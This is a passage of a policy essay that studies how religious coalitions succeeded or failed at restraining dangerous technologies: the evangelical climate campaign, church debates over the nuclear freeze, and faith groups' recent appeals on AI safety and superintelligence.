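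Evangelical institutions could all keep the doctrine of stewardship through the split because they disagreed about which policies it required. In its standing statement, *Caring for God's Creation*, the National Association of Evangelicals still tells Christians to approach the stewardship of creation "with humility and caution," and in 2022 it published a long report on the biblical basis for responding to climate change. The Southern Baptist policy office had affirmed a duty to care for the environment in 2008 while remaining cautious about whether humans were warming the planet.

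### Why the attack came

Bean and Teles attribute the attack to evangelicals' place in the Republican Party. They borrow political scientist Daniel Schlozman's term "anchor group" for a movement so closely tied to a party that each side polices positions that would hurt the other. Veldman, Wald and colleagues report in *Who are American evangelical Protestants and why do they matter* that white evangelicals were only about 17% of Americans in the later 2010s but 46% of Republican voters in 2016. Those numbers give them great influence over the party's position on abortion. In return, the party's other members expect evangelical leaders not to support policies that would seriously harm those members. A limit on carbon threatened the coal and oil industries and conflicted with the belief in free markets that unites much of the party.

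The best evidence for this explanation is the testimony of Barrett Duke, who worked under Land as policy director. Duke said he went to the Sandy Cove meeting willing to listen, but disliked being told to believe Houghton because Houghton was an evangelical. He later heard Beisner speak at the Heritage Foundation. He also objected to the cost of the proposed remedies, which he put at trillions of dollars and millions of jobs. But he added that economic conservatives had been "more concerned" about Cizik's position than religious conservatives were, and that Cizik's name had come up at their policy lunches as someone harming the cause. A Southern Baptist official has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much his secular allies influenced him, so his account is stronger evidence than the same charge from an environmentalist. It is still one man's memory, and Duke might have opposed the bill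 because of its cost even without any pressure.

The dispute also concerned who could speak for evangelicals. Dobson, Land and Colson had spent decades establishing abortion, sexual morality and religious liberty as the movement's main political concerns, and magazines were now presenting Cizik as its new voice. Duke said the pictures of Cizik "really brought it to a head." The publicity that environmental foundations had paid for therefore helped provoke the attack.

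Pogue also thinks that politics mattered more than theology, and the history supports him. Evangelical teaching on stewardship was much the same in 1970, 1993 and 2010, so it can't by itself explain why evangelicals took very different positions on the environment in those years. After Cizik resigned, Land said that he hoped for "a little more Francis Schaeffer and a little less Al Gore." Pogue's account of how much changed is less secure, because if few pastors ever preached on the environment, most evangelicals may have had no settled view for the think tanks to change.

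### Why ordinary believers accepted it

Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion, found evidence against many environmentalists' assumption that evangelicals ignore climate change because they expect Jesus to return soon. She did interviews and fieldwork in 2011 and 2012, and discusses the results in Lohr's *The Gospel of Climate Change Skepticism*, an interview about her book. She found a few "hot" millennialists, who watched eagerly for signs of the end, and far more "cool" ones, who believed in Christ's return but did not think anyone could predict it. One man told her, "We live like he's coming today, but plan like he's coming tomorrow." If belief in the end times were the main cause, she would have expected many more people to welcome climate change as a sign of it.

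Veldman found a better explanation in what sociologists call an embattled mentality, the sense that a secular culture has been pushing Christians out of public life since the 1960s. Court decisions against school prayer and in favour of abortion had led conservative evangelicals to distrust whatever liberals supported. Christian broadcasters could therefore present climate warnings as another attack on their faith by people who denied that God was in control. This helps explain why listeners accepted arguments that came from economic think tanks.

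Veldman dates the change later than Pogue does. She thinks evangelicals were always somewhat more sceptical than other Americans, but that scepticism became the normal view only after the backlash of 2006. She held her interviews after the backlash, so they can't show this directly. Pew polls give some support, since the share of evangelicals who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 70% in 2006 to 58% in 2008. But Republican acceptance of climate science was also falling quickly, so the dispute within the churches can't account for all of the decline. Pogue and Veldman may both be right if publishers and think tanks changed their message in the early 1990s and most churchgoers did not have to choose a side until a bill was in prospect.

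### Why the signers gave way

Bean and Teles argue that the collapse happened because the Evangelical Climate Initiative had convening power but lacked mobilised power. Convening power is the ability to bring leaders together and collect their signatures through shared identity and networks. Mobilised power is an organised base of supporters with strong policy demands who will stay in a fight when opposed.

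Katharine Wilkinson, who wrote *Between God and Green*, interviewed the signers, and their accounts strongly support this claim. Few had been willing to spend much time on the cause or take any risk for it. John Phelan of North Park, a Christian university, said that he had signed, read the materials and "not been heavily involved." Litfin said that his first duty was to lead Wheaton College. Andy Crouch of *Christianity Today* called himself "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures." A person inside the campaign told Wilkinson that its funders had hoped for zealots and found perhaps a handful. People who sign a public appeal usually want to seem committed to it, so these admissions are convincing. According to Bean and Teles, none of the megachurch pastors who signed was willing to criticise Dobson publicly for his attacks on Cizik.

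Many signers also lacked support in their own congregations. Joel Hunter led a Florida church of more than 20,000 people, where the basic science of climate change was still controversial. The assistant pastor who ran its creation-care work avoided mentioning climate change so as not to drive members away.

The problem was worse because evangelicals have no bishops to settle an argument. Peter Illyn, a pastor who had helped defend the Endangered Species Act, estimated that there were 100,000 gatekeepers, since every local pastor was one. He thought groups like the Cornwall Alliance only needed to start a debate about the climate, not win it, because busy pastors would then choose an uncontroversial good deed such as digging a well in Africa.

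Some activists did make progress in congregations. Alexis Chase, an Episcopal priest in Georgia, offered Southern Baptist churches energy audits and classes on saving power at home. At the end of a class, her group gave people the number of their local electricity cooperative, which was planning new coal plants. Members of five churches called, and partly as a result the developers dropped two of three proposed plants. But Chase's method depended on presenting the calls as household thrift, because the leaders she worked with insisted that talk of climate policy would provoke conservatives in their churches.

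Ball said that the network had always wanted to build a movement in local churches, and estimated that connecting such a movement to a policy fight would take at least three to five years. He said foundations would pay for a media campaign tied to a bill but seldom for building a movement. Ball had an interest in blaming the funders, but one of them largely agreed. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund called the grant "much more of a tactical play" than an attempt to build an institution.

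Bean and Teles say the attacks made it harder to recruit new signers, but the Evangelical Climate Initiative later claimed on its web page, *Climate Change an Evangelical Call To Action*, that more than 300 leaders had signed, over three times the original number. This growth does not fit the story of an immediate collapse, though it need not contradict the main argument. If signatures more than tripled while the cause lost ground in Congress and among churchgoers, the number of signatures was a poor measure of its strength.

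The theory is weaker on what would have worked. Bean and Teles wrote in their report that the campaign "might have held together" with a base in the churches, and they wrote in *God and Climate*, a shorter version, that without one "it had no chance at all." But they have no example of an evangelical movement with such a base defeating a core Republican interest. Their main comparison is criminal justice reform, where thousands of evangelicals who had volunteered in prisons would have defended their leaders. Those reformers also had weaker opponents, however, because no important group in the party was committed to long sentences. The fight over the Endangered Species Act suggests that thin support can be enough when opposition is mild. Together, the cases suggest that a campaign needs a stronger base against stronger opponents, but they don't show whether any base could have been strong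 enough against the energy industry and its allies.

Bean and Teles disclose that the Hewlett Foundation had helped pay for the climate campaign and also funded the project at New America, a think tank, for which they wrote their report. They are hard on foundations, so Hewlett's support for the project does not seem to have secured a flattering verdict. But they advise funders to commit money for longer and understand believers better, which still assumes that funders could have succeeded. Perhaps many evangelicals understood the proposal well enough and, like Duke, thought it too expensive.

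### Conditions for failure

The following conditions for failure come from this case. The campaign met all of them at once, so its history can't show which was decisive. The network also had thin support in 1996, when it won. Each condition is worded so that researchers can look for evidence of it in other religious campaigns.

- The policy would impose large costs on a core member of the party that most of the believers support. The evidence would be lobbying or spending against the policy by that member, and requests to religious leaders for help.
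- The campaign's strength consists mainly of signatures. A researcher could count how many signers have preached on the issue, given money or staff time to it, or defended an ally under attack.
- The signers' own congregations dispute the basic facts. Polls of members would show this, as would staff who avoid the subject.
- Opponents share the campaign's religious language and already have an organisation, a rival statement and access to broadcasters.
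- Critics can attack the campaign without losing members, donors or allies. The test is what happened to the first prominent leader who did so.
- Most of the money comes from outside the religious community, for a period that ends with a particular vote, and from funders who also support causes that the believers reject.
- The best-known advocate works for a body that has not endorsed the position, so opponents can put pressure on the employer.

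## How churches divided over nuclear weapons and the Soviet threat

The evangelicals who wanted a limit on carbon had powerful opponents at home but no foreign enemy. Twenty years earlier, American churches had debated nuclear weapons, and that debate was much closer to the one over AI. The weapons could end civilisation, the proposal was for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building them at the same time, and the Soviet government was officially atheist.

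### The freeze proposal

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each could verify. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted it in 1980. Each country could already destroy the other, so supporters thought more weapons added danger without adding safety. They wanted the halt first and reductions afterwards. They also thought a complete halt would be easier to police than a limit on numbers, because a single new missile would prove a violation, without anyone having to count the rest.

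A nuclear freeze was popular with voters. In 1982 about 30% of them could vote on one, in ten states and 37 cities and counties, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. New Jersey's ballot measure called for a "mutual, verifiable halt," and every county in the state approved it. The National Council of Churches, which represents mainline Protestant and Orthodox denominations, backed the freeze. Some Protestant and Jewish bodies criticised American nuclear policy more sharply than the Catholic bishops did.

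The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* makes a serious case against a freeze. It argues that the Soviet Union was ahead, that a freeze would be hard to verify, and that it would make real reductions harder to get. Which side was ahead depended on what one counted, because the Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles while the Americans had more warheads on submarines and bombers.

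### The bishops' reasoning

*The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter by the National Conference of Catholic Bishops (1983), was the most thorough religious argument about nuclear weapons in the period. The bishops relied mainly on the just-war tradition, the church's teaching on when war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. They called themselves part of the "first generation since Genesis with the power to threaten the created order," but they did not base their case on stewardship.

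Two just-war rules mattered most: discrimination, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids causing harm out of scale with the good hoped for. The bishops concluded from the rule of discrimination that nobody may aim nuclear weapons at cities, even after an enemy has destroyed American ones. Officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the American war plan listed 60 military targets inside Moscow and 40,000 across the Soviet Union, and the same officials agreed that striking such targets in large numbers would kill almost as many civilians as bombing cities deliberately. The bishops therefore judged such attacks disproportionate, whatever the planners intended.

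The bishops also opposed starting a nuclear war on any scale. NATO's policy was to use small nuclear weapons if the Soviet army was winning a conventional war in Europe. The bishops asked whether leaders in such a war would know what was happening, whether commanders could still choose targets precisely, and what would prevent computer errors. They put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited, which was sensible given that nobody had any experience to draw on.

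The hardest problem was deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening terrible retaliation. Christianity Today quoted the puzzle in its report on an earlier draft: "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The bishops followed him with what they called a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, on these terms:

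- Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so planning to win a long nuclear war is unacceptable.
- A country may keep enough weapons to deter an attack but may not seek superiority.
- Governments must judge each new weapon or strategy by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

On these grounds they opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles but were themselves easy to hit, since such weapons are useful mainly for striking first. They recommended an immediate, bilateral and verifiable halt to new weapons systems, followed by deep cuts.

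Critics on both sides thought this acceptance of deterrence was incoherent. Pacifists held that it was as wrong to threaten a massacre as to commit one. Supporters of deterrence argued that a threat works only if a country is willing to carry it out. The bishops also acknowledged that some of their colleagues feared people would use the letter to defend a bigger arsenal. The third condition was open to this misuse because it had no deadline, so a government could claim for decades to be moving toward disarmament. But the conditions helped a Catholic in Congress decide how to vote on a particular missile, which a plain condemnation of nuclear weapons would not have done.

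The bishops wrote that Americans "need have no illusions" about Soviet repression, and that they could not have published such a letter in Eastern Europe. They thought the Soviet leaders' different morality was a reason to negotiate carefully but not a reason to refuse, because both countries would lose a nuclear war and had already signed useful agreements. The bishops rejected unilateral disarmament but favoured limited first steps that would lapse if the Soviets did not respond. Their model was President Kennedy's 1963 decision to stop testing, which led to a partial test ban treaty. This approach resembles the matching strategy of the distrustful steward in the two-country example.

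### How criticism changed the drafts

Five bishops wrote the letter, and their views ranged from hawkish to openly pacifist, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*. Starting in July 1981, they held 14 hearings and questioned 36 witnesses, including the secretary of defence. They also sent out drafts for comment. When news leaked that the first draft was dovish, William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, asked fellow Catholics to press the administration's views on the bishops, Time reported. Conservative Catholics drafted a rival letter, consulted more than 200 people about it and sent copies to the Vatican. In January 1983 American bishops met European colleagues in Rome, where they agreed on principles but differed over how to apply them.

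The pressure had some effect. The second draft had called for a "halt" to new nuclear weapons, but the third called for a "curb," which would have allowed production to continue at a slower rate. Education Week (1983) reported that Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, who chaired the committee, called the new draft more "flexible," in line with the views of some conservative clergy and the administration. But when the full conference met in Chicago in May, the bishops restored "halt" and approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

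They left room for dissent, however. They wrote that their support for a halt did not endorse any particular political initiative, and that their judgements on specific policies were not binding in conscience. A Catholic could therefore reject their advice on first use of nuclear weapons, but not the rule against killing civilians.

The administration's failure in Chicago shows one advantage of a hierarchy. Opponents could lobby the committee, but once the bishops had voted, the church had an official position. Evangelicals had no such vote to settle their later dispute over climate change.

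### Reagan's appeal to evangelicals

On 8 March 1983, two months before the bishops' vote, President Reagan spoke to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando. Letters in the Reagan Library's *Evangelicals* file show that the association's lobbyist, Robert Dugan, invited him in December 1982 and proposed that he explain his position on defence. Dugan told a White House aide that the speech could be "strategic politically," because evangelicals had not yet made up their minds. He added that his office was "working behind the scenes to counteract some of the drift" towards the freeze, although the association had taken no position on it.

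Reagan (1983) spent most of his "Evil Empire" speech on abortion, school prayer and parental rights. When he turned to the nuclear freeze, he began with practical objections. He said it would reward the Soviet build-up, leave American weapons to age, remove the Soviets' reason to negotiate cuts and be "virtually impossible to verify." He preferred his own proposals to halve the number of strategic ballistic missiles and eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles.

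Reagan then made the choice a moral one. He called Soviet leaders "the focus of evil in the modern world" and urged the pastors to beware "the temptation of pride," meaning the temptation to declare themselves above the conflict and blame both sides equally. He saw pride in refusing to take sides, whereas Riedener, following Aquinas, found it in people who build what they can't control. Neither charge settles the matter, since a person can think one government much worse than another and still want both to stop building missiles, as the Catholic bishops did.

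Reagan also told a story about a young father who would rather see his little girls "die now, still believing in God" than grow up under communism and lose their faith. Reagan called this a profound truth. A leader with the father's preferences would race whenever the rival did, as in the two-country example. A trustee would object that the girls had not agreed to the risk.

An agreement with good inspections would answer the practical objection about verification, but inspections could not answer the moral objection that the Soviet government was evil. A listener who rejected the freeze on moral grounds would therefore have little reason to accept any other agreement with Moscow. But Reagan said in the same speech that he wanted verifiable reductions and, one day, the elimination of all nuclear weapons. He had the first two marks of competitive nationalism, but he was willing to negotiate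 restraint before America had won.

### How evangelicals responded

The audience applauded often, but Reagan did not get the endorsement of the National Association of Evangelicals. Its president, Arthur Gay, sat on the stage and did not clap for Reagan's remarks on the nuclear freeze, according to Christianity Today's *Reagan Courts Evangelical Clout against Nuclear Freeze*. Gay estimated that at least a quarter of the membership, which included Mennonites and other traditionally pacifist churches, opposed all war or all nuclear war. Even if they were only a tenth, he said, "we would have no right to quash that important corrective." Christianity Today's *NAE's Social Awareness Grows* reported that the association had passed a resolution the year before expressing "deep concern about the threat of a nuclear holocaust" and urging arms control.

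A day after the speech, the theologians Ron Sider and Harold O. J. Brown debated the issue. Sider, who later helped found the Evangelical Environmental Network, argued that the scale of nuclear war had made just-war theory useless. Brown defended deterrence and warned that a freeze might turn out to be unilateral. Outside the association, the television preacher Jerry Falwell sent a fund-raising letter against "freeze-niks." Francis Schaeffer, who had taught that humans are stewards of nature, was a prominent supporter of "peace through strength." His example shows that a belief in stewardship did little to determine a person's view of the arms race.

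Many leaders wanted to avoid the subject. Thomas Zimmerman, who headed the Assemblies of God, the association's largest denomination, said that it had not grown by taking up divisive issues. Sider complained that the most prominent evangelical organisation was staying neutral on the most important issue in society.

Two months after the speech, Gallup polled 1,540 adults for the association. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* gives these results:

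| Question | Evangelicals | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Favour an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries | 60% | 75% of non-evangelicals |
| Favour a unilateral freeze | 15% | 22% of the public |
| Approve of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms | 41% | 43% of the public |

Reagan had therefore not turned most evangelicals against a mutual freeze. Only 17% of the sample, about 260 people, counted as evangelical, so these figures could be off by about six points. Jim Bell, the consultant who analysed the poll for the association, called the support hypothetical because 76% of evangelicals did not believe the Soviets would allow inspections. He was probably James S. Bell Jr., a former director of Gallup's religion poll who is named on the Counter Freeze Committee's March 1983 prospectus, *Nuclear Freeze Lobby Scandal*. If so, he was not neutral, but his reading fits the poll results.

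### Whether Catholic opinion moved

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, argued in 1985 that the bishops' letter had changed Catholic opinion. He compared General Social Survey answers from before and after the letter was published and found that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on the military had risen by about 20 points in a year.

The political scientist Kenneth Wald tested this claim in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992). He agreed that Catholics had turned against military spending but called the change "sharp but short-lived." According to Gallup, by 1985 Catholics were only 5% more inclined than Protestants to say that the country spent too much, about the same gap as before the letter.

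The survey question was also an imperfect measure because it was about spending on "the military, armaments and defense," not about nuclear weapons. In 1984 the researchers tested new wordings, so only about a third of the roughly 1,500 people surveyed answered the original question. That third would have included roughly 120 Catholics, which makes the change uncertain by about ten points either way. Two other scholars found a clear difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the original wording, and concluded that the groups did not really differ. Wald thought the original question was better because it was more specific.

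Four years after the letter came out, fewer than a third of Catholics said they had heard of it. If it had influenced only that third, their opposition to military spending would have had to rise by at least 60 points to produce Greeley's figure. Some people may have forgotten the letter by then, and Wald suggested that others could have absorbed its ideas from the news without knowing where they came from. Events such as Reagan's military build-up could also have moved opinion, but would not explain why Catholics moved more than Protestants.

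Wald found that the letter had the most effect on Catholics with strong ties to the church. Devout Catholics had previously tended to be more nationalistic, so the letter briefly reversed a long-standing pattern. This is better evidence of religious influence than Greeley's overall figure, because a general change in public mood would not have had its greatest effect on the most committed Catholics.

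Few parishes followed up on the letter. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In 1989, 28% of Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had heard about abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference distributed information but gave parishes no programme for discussing the letter. Bernardin had hoped that it would not end up "gathering dust on the shelf." The bishops were able to come together and agree on a demanding text, but they did little to mobilise Catholics behind it.

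### The churches and later arms control

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. On 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops approved their letter, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. John Cort, writing in the magazine *Dissent*, credited the bishops with "a nice sense of timing."

The timing proves little, because Democrats gained 26 House seats between the two votes. But even if all of those seats had switched from opposing the freeze to supporting it, they would explain only 52 votes of the 131-vote shift in the margin, so other members must have changed sides too. The churches may have given them a reason, but so did the referendums, and amendments had made the resolution easier to support.

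It was also an easy vote for the House, because the freeze resolution could not bind the president. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze that October. Later in May the same House released money for the MX, a large, accurate missile that the administration planned to put in vulnerable silos. The bishops had opposed this kind of weapon. The next year most Catholic voters voted to re-elect Reagan.

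In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range land-based missiles and allow inspectors in both countries. Reagan had first proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, before the bishops wrote their first draft, so their letter can't have been the source of the idea. Zakheim, in *Winning the Cold War*, argues that Reagan needed the MX to get reductions. In the Denver Catholic, the Catholic writer George Weigel credits the collapse of Soviet communism with reducing the danger. Both explanations have to account for Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 without any influence from American churches, inherited a weak economy, and accepted inspections that his predecessors had resisted.

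The best evidence that the churches mattered is that administration officials testified, wrote letters and sought allies in Rome to oppose them, because they thought the bishops could weaken support for new weapons. Pressure from the churches and the larger freeze movement probably made it politically riskier for Reagan to appear uninterested in negotiation. It is hard to credit the churches with more. Wald records a suggestion that the letter helped secure Senate ratification of SALT II, an earlier arms treaty, but the Senate never ratified it.

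### What made restraint acceptable, and where AI differs

The clearest lesson for advocates of pacing comes from the Gallup poll, in which evangelicals were four times as likely to support a mutual, verifiable freeze as a freeze by the United States alone. The bishops made the same distinction. Religious leaders could ask patriotic congregations to accept restraint because they were asking the Soviet Union to accept it too, and because verification meant nobody had to trust the Soviets' word.

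The argument shifted to rivalry when speakers treated the Soviet government's wickedness as reason enough to reject the proposal. Believers who think a rival cannot keep any agreement will see little point in designing inspections for it. The 76% of evangelicals who doubted in 1983 that the Soviets would accept inspectors had good reason, but a Soviet government agreed to them within five years, so the regime's character was a poor guide to what it would later sign.

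The comparison with AI is limited because governments owned the nuclear weapons, while private companies build and profit from the most capable AI. An American law could restrain American developers without a treaty, but opponents could then call it unilateral, the kind of freeze few evangelicals would accept. A slowdown would also hurt the companies' customers, investors and lobbyists, and it could delay cures for disease, which halting warhead production did not.

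Verifying limits on AI would also be different. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and they can find large data centres, but they can't show what a company is training inside one or whether better software has reduced the computing power it needs, so inspectors would need access to the company's work.

The bishops' acceptance of deterrence also has no simple equivalent in AI. They could tolerate unused weapons while diplomats negotiated, because the catastrophe would begin only if somebody launched them. An AI system can become dangerous before its release, during training or internal use. A church that wanted to attach similar conditions to AI would have to apply them much earlier, when a company decides what to train.

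## The faith coalitions on AI and whether they can withstand opposition

At a summit in Rome in October 2025, Jewish and Christian leaders wrote that "we must not develop superintelligence until we agree it is safe, controllable" and wanted by the public. By superintelligence they meant AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Over the next fourteen months, religious groups wrote to Congress, held more summits, set up a task force and met with AI companies. Most of their requests would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A few would do more, but no opponent has yet pressed the groups on these as hard as Richard Cizik was pressed on climate change.

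### The red line on superintelligence

The American Security Foundation hosted the Rome summit. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names the foundation and the main signers but no donors. The signer with the largest constituency was Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and several Jewish scholars also signed. So did Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative Washington think tank, according to the center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025).

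The signers said people have a responsibility "to steward our humanity and our world," but they argued mainly from human dignity, as Pope Leo later did. They wanted AI to be accurate and transparent, to protect privacy and to serve the common good. They also called for independent evaluation of AI systems.

Johnnie Moore signed too, five months after he and Samuel Rodriguez told President Trump that America must win the AI race. Their letter did not address what should happen if winning meant building a machine nobody could control. The Rome red line has no exception for a country whose rival is about to build such a machine, so Moore has at least signed on to restraint in that case.

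The signers did not say who would enforce the red line, and it covers only superintelligence. If AI models take over improving AI, a laboratory could go from a permitted system to a forbidden one within months, so it would have to slow down well before the line to be sure of stopping at it. Because the line does not require that earlier slowdown, a believer could sign the Rome statement and still oppose pacing.

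In the same month, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Paolo Benanti, the priest who advises the Vatican on technology, signed the statement alongside the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. (Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.) Only governments could impose such a ban, so this is the clearest request to lawmakers that any prominent religious figure has endorsed.

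The Rome group met again in Athens around the time Leo published his encyclical in May 2026. The National Association of Evangelicals reported that participants reaffirmed their principles and launched Moral Compass, an initiative to bring religious and technical people together, train religious leaders and measure how well AI systems match religious values. The association's account does not mention the red line or any request to lawmakers. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, gives the coalition's purpose as "We must shape AI before it shapes us." That purpose does not commit anyone to going slower, and Gloo's executives would agree with it.

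### The Catholic bishops and the Nobel laureates

The Catholic bishops of the United States have done the most lobbying. In June 2025, several of their committee chairmen sent Congress a letter of principles and recommendations (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). They asked for more transparency, rules on autonomous weapons and better protection of children and workers, according to Digital Watch's *AI must protect dignity, say US bishops*. A year later, the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about the encyclical's policy implications (Desciak 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*).

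On 16 September 2026 the U.S. bishops' Administrative Committee, which acts as their board, met representatives of technology firms. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee then created a task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose, whose diocese is in Silicon Valley. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and for laws to protect children online.

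Cantú told the full conference in November that the task force would help lobby for guardrails on the development and use of AI, according to the Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The bishops also changed their investment rules, which other Catholic institutions follow, to exclude companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person."

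The word "development" matters because pacing is about development, while most other AI laws are about use. But the bishops have not named a bill, a waiting period or a test that a model must pass. Their 1983 letter was specific enough to guide a vote on a particular missile, but a request for guardrails is too vague to do the same, since nearly every politician can claim to favour them. The investment rule is similarly hard to judge until the bishops sell shares in a particular company.

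Part of the reason may be that the bishops lack expertise. Cantú said in a video that people are right to doubt the bishops' knowledge of technology, but that the bishops are learning quickly. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist and one of the task force's three academic consultants, told the Associated Press that he mostly brings concerns about healthcare.

The Vatican has been more direct about catastrophe. In July 2026 it hosted an assembly on AI and nuclear war, inspired by the encyclical, with more than 200 scientists, peace campaigners and others. The assembly ended with a declaration at Rome's city hall, according to Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed it. The assembly also called on the public to mobilise before people lose control entirely.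 Adibuah (2026), in *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, quotes its central demand: "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear." More than 20 laureates gathered in Rome again that December, according to EWTN News' *Nobel laureates meet Pope Leo XIV to discuss AI’s impact* (2026).

The declaration combines two dangers that need different remedies. A government can leave nuclear launch decisions to people rather than AI, and a nuclear power might accept that rule because a false alarm could destroy it too. Keeping control of a very capable AI system is harder, because nobody has shown how to do it. At the signing, Cardinal Baldo Reina said that no algorithm should be at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. His statement plainly covers launching missiles, but less clearly covers training a model.

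The declaration also has little connection to the American voters who would have to support a law. All the religious speakers Independent Catholic News names were Catholic clergy, and the laureates addressed the nuclear powers in general. White evangelicals, who have the most influence on a Republican president, had no visible part in the declaration.

### Requests about children, work, weapons and religious accuracy

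In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to use the annual defence bill to override state laws on AI. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, reports that the Word & Wisdom coalition led the effort. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular group that lobbies on AI safety, publicised the appeal and posted its text. The signers wanted lawmakers to protect children online, stop people using AI to make sexual images of others without consent, defend workers against opaque algorithms, and leave states free to try their own policies.

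None of those requests mentions catastrophe. In the text that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, the signers say they want "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos" and call AI "a tool to be stewarded wisely," the letter's only use of the idea of stewardship. The letter is still indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, because states can regulate the developers of the most capable models as well as the makers of chatbots, and a federal override could remove both kinds of law.

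Nineteen of the signers were rabbis, many of whom named their congregation. The Christians mostly signed as heads of advocacy groups and institutes, including Kim, Salguero and Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative legal organisation. The signers represent a broad range of opinion, but few of the Christians preach to the same people every week.

This issue was easy to win. The signers noted that an earlier attempt to override state AI laws had lost by 99 votes to 1. When almost every senator already agrees, it is hard to tell whether the clergy made any difference. Environmental foundations read too much into a similar success with the Endangered Species Act. Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, especially one that costs an industry money.

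*How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), a *TIME* article, describes a more experienced group, the Faith Family Technology network. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies runs it with Brad Littlejohn, and it holds weekly meetings of policy writers, technologists and religious leaders. Its members circulated letters against overriding state laws, worked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, and helped shape the final text of Republican senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. No other religious effort on AI is known to have such close ties to Republican politics. The network's successes so far concern children and the powers of the states.

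One of two even narrower requests came in April 2026, when 20 religious leaders asked the armed services committees of Congress for enforceable limits on autonomous weapons. They said the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* reports that they thought the military was adopting AI faster than law and morality could keep up. Such limits would close off one route to disaster without restricting what companies train.

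The other request concerns how chatbots describe religion. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) reported that Gerrit Gong, one of its senior leaders, called at the Rome summit for a test of whether AI models portray faiths accurately and respectfully. Believers have good reason to want this, since many people now ask chatbots what Mormons or Muslims believe. A company can also grant this request without slowing down or giving up revenue.

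The wide range of requests helps hold the coalition together, because a rabbi, a Southern Baptist and a Catholic bishop can all support protecting children. It could also let a politician or company satisfy most of the coalition without doing anything about the most dangerous systems.

### Work in churches, mosques and other communities

The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI convenes Faith Leaders for Secure AI, the clearest attempt to enlist local clergy. Its web page, a draft with a placeholder for a newspaper quotation, offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas, an eight-week course for small groups and a monthly digest. The page set the first online meeting for 23 June. It warns that companies are building AI faster than anyone can ensure it respects human dignity, but it does not ask for any particular law.

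It also promises recruits that joining obliges them to do "nothing beyond what you choose." They need not raise money, speak publicly or even let anyone know they have joined. This is sensible because busy pastors avoid anything that looks like a new programme, but it attracts the kind of member who let the creation-care campaign down.

A second project reaches beyond Christianity. The Institute for Security and Technology and the group AI and Faith are writing curricula for pastors, imams and religious teachers, with support from the Future of Life Institute. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* says they will try the discussion guides and videos in non-denominational churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* lists several Muslim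 members, including Jawad Khaki, of a mosque near Seattle, and Mahan Mirza, of the University of Notre Dame.

Jews have had a larger role than Muslims in the statements to lawmakers, as the 43 signatures on the letter show. A member of a Buddhist initiative on AI also signed it. Work with Muslims and Buddhists seems unlikely to decide an American vote soon, but it could matter more abroad, because any agreement to slow AI down would need support in countries with few Christians.

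### The companies' outreach to clergy

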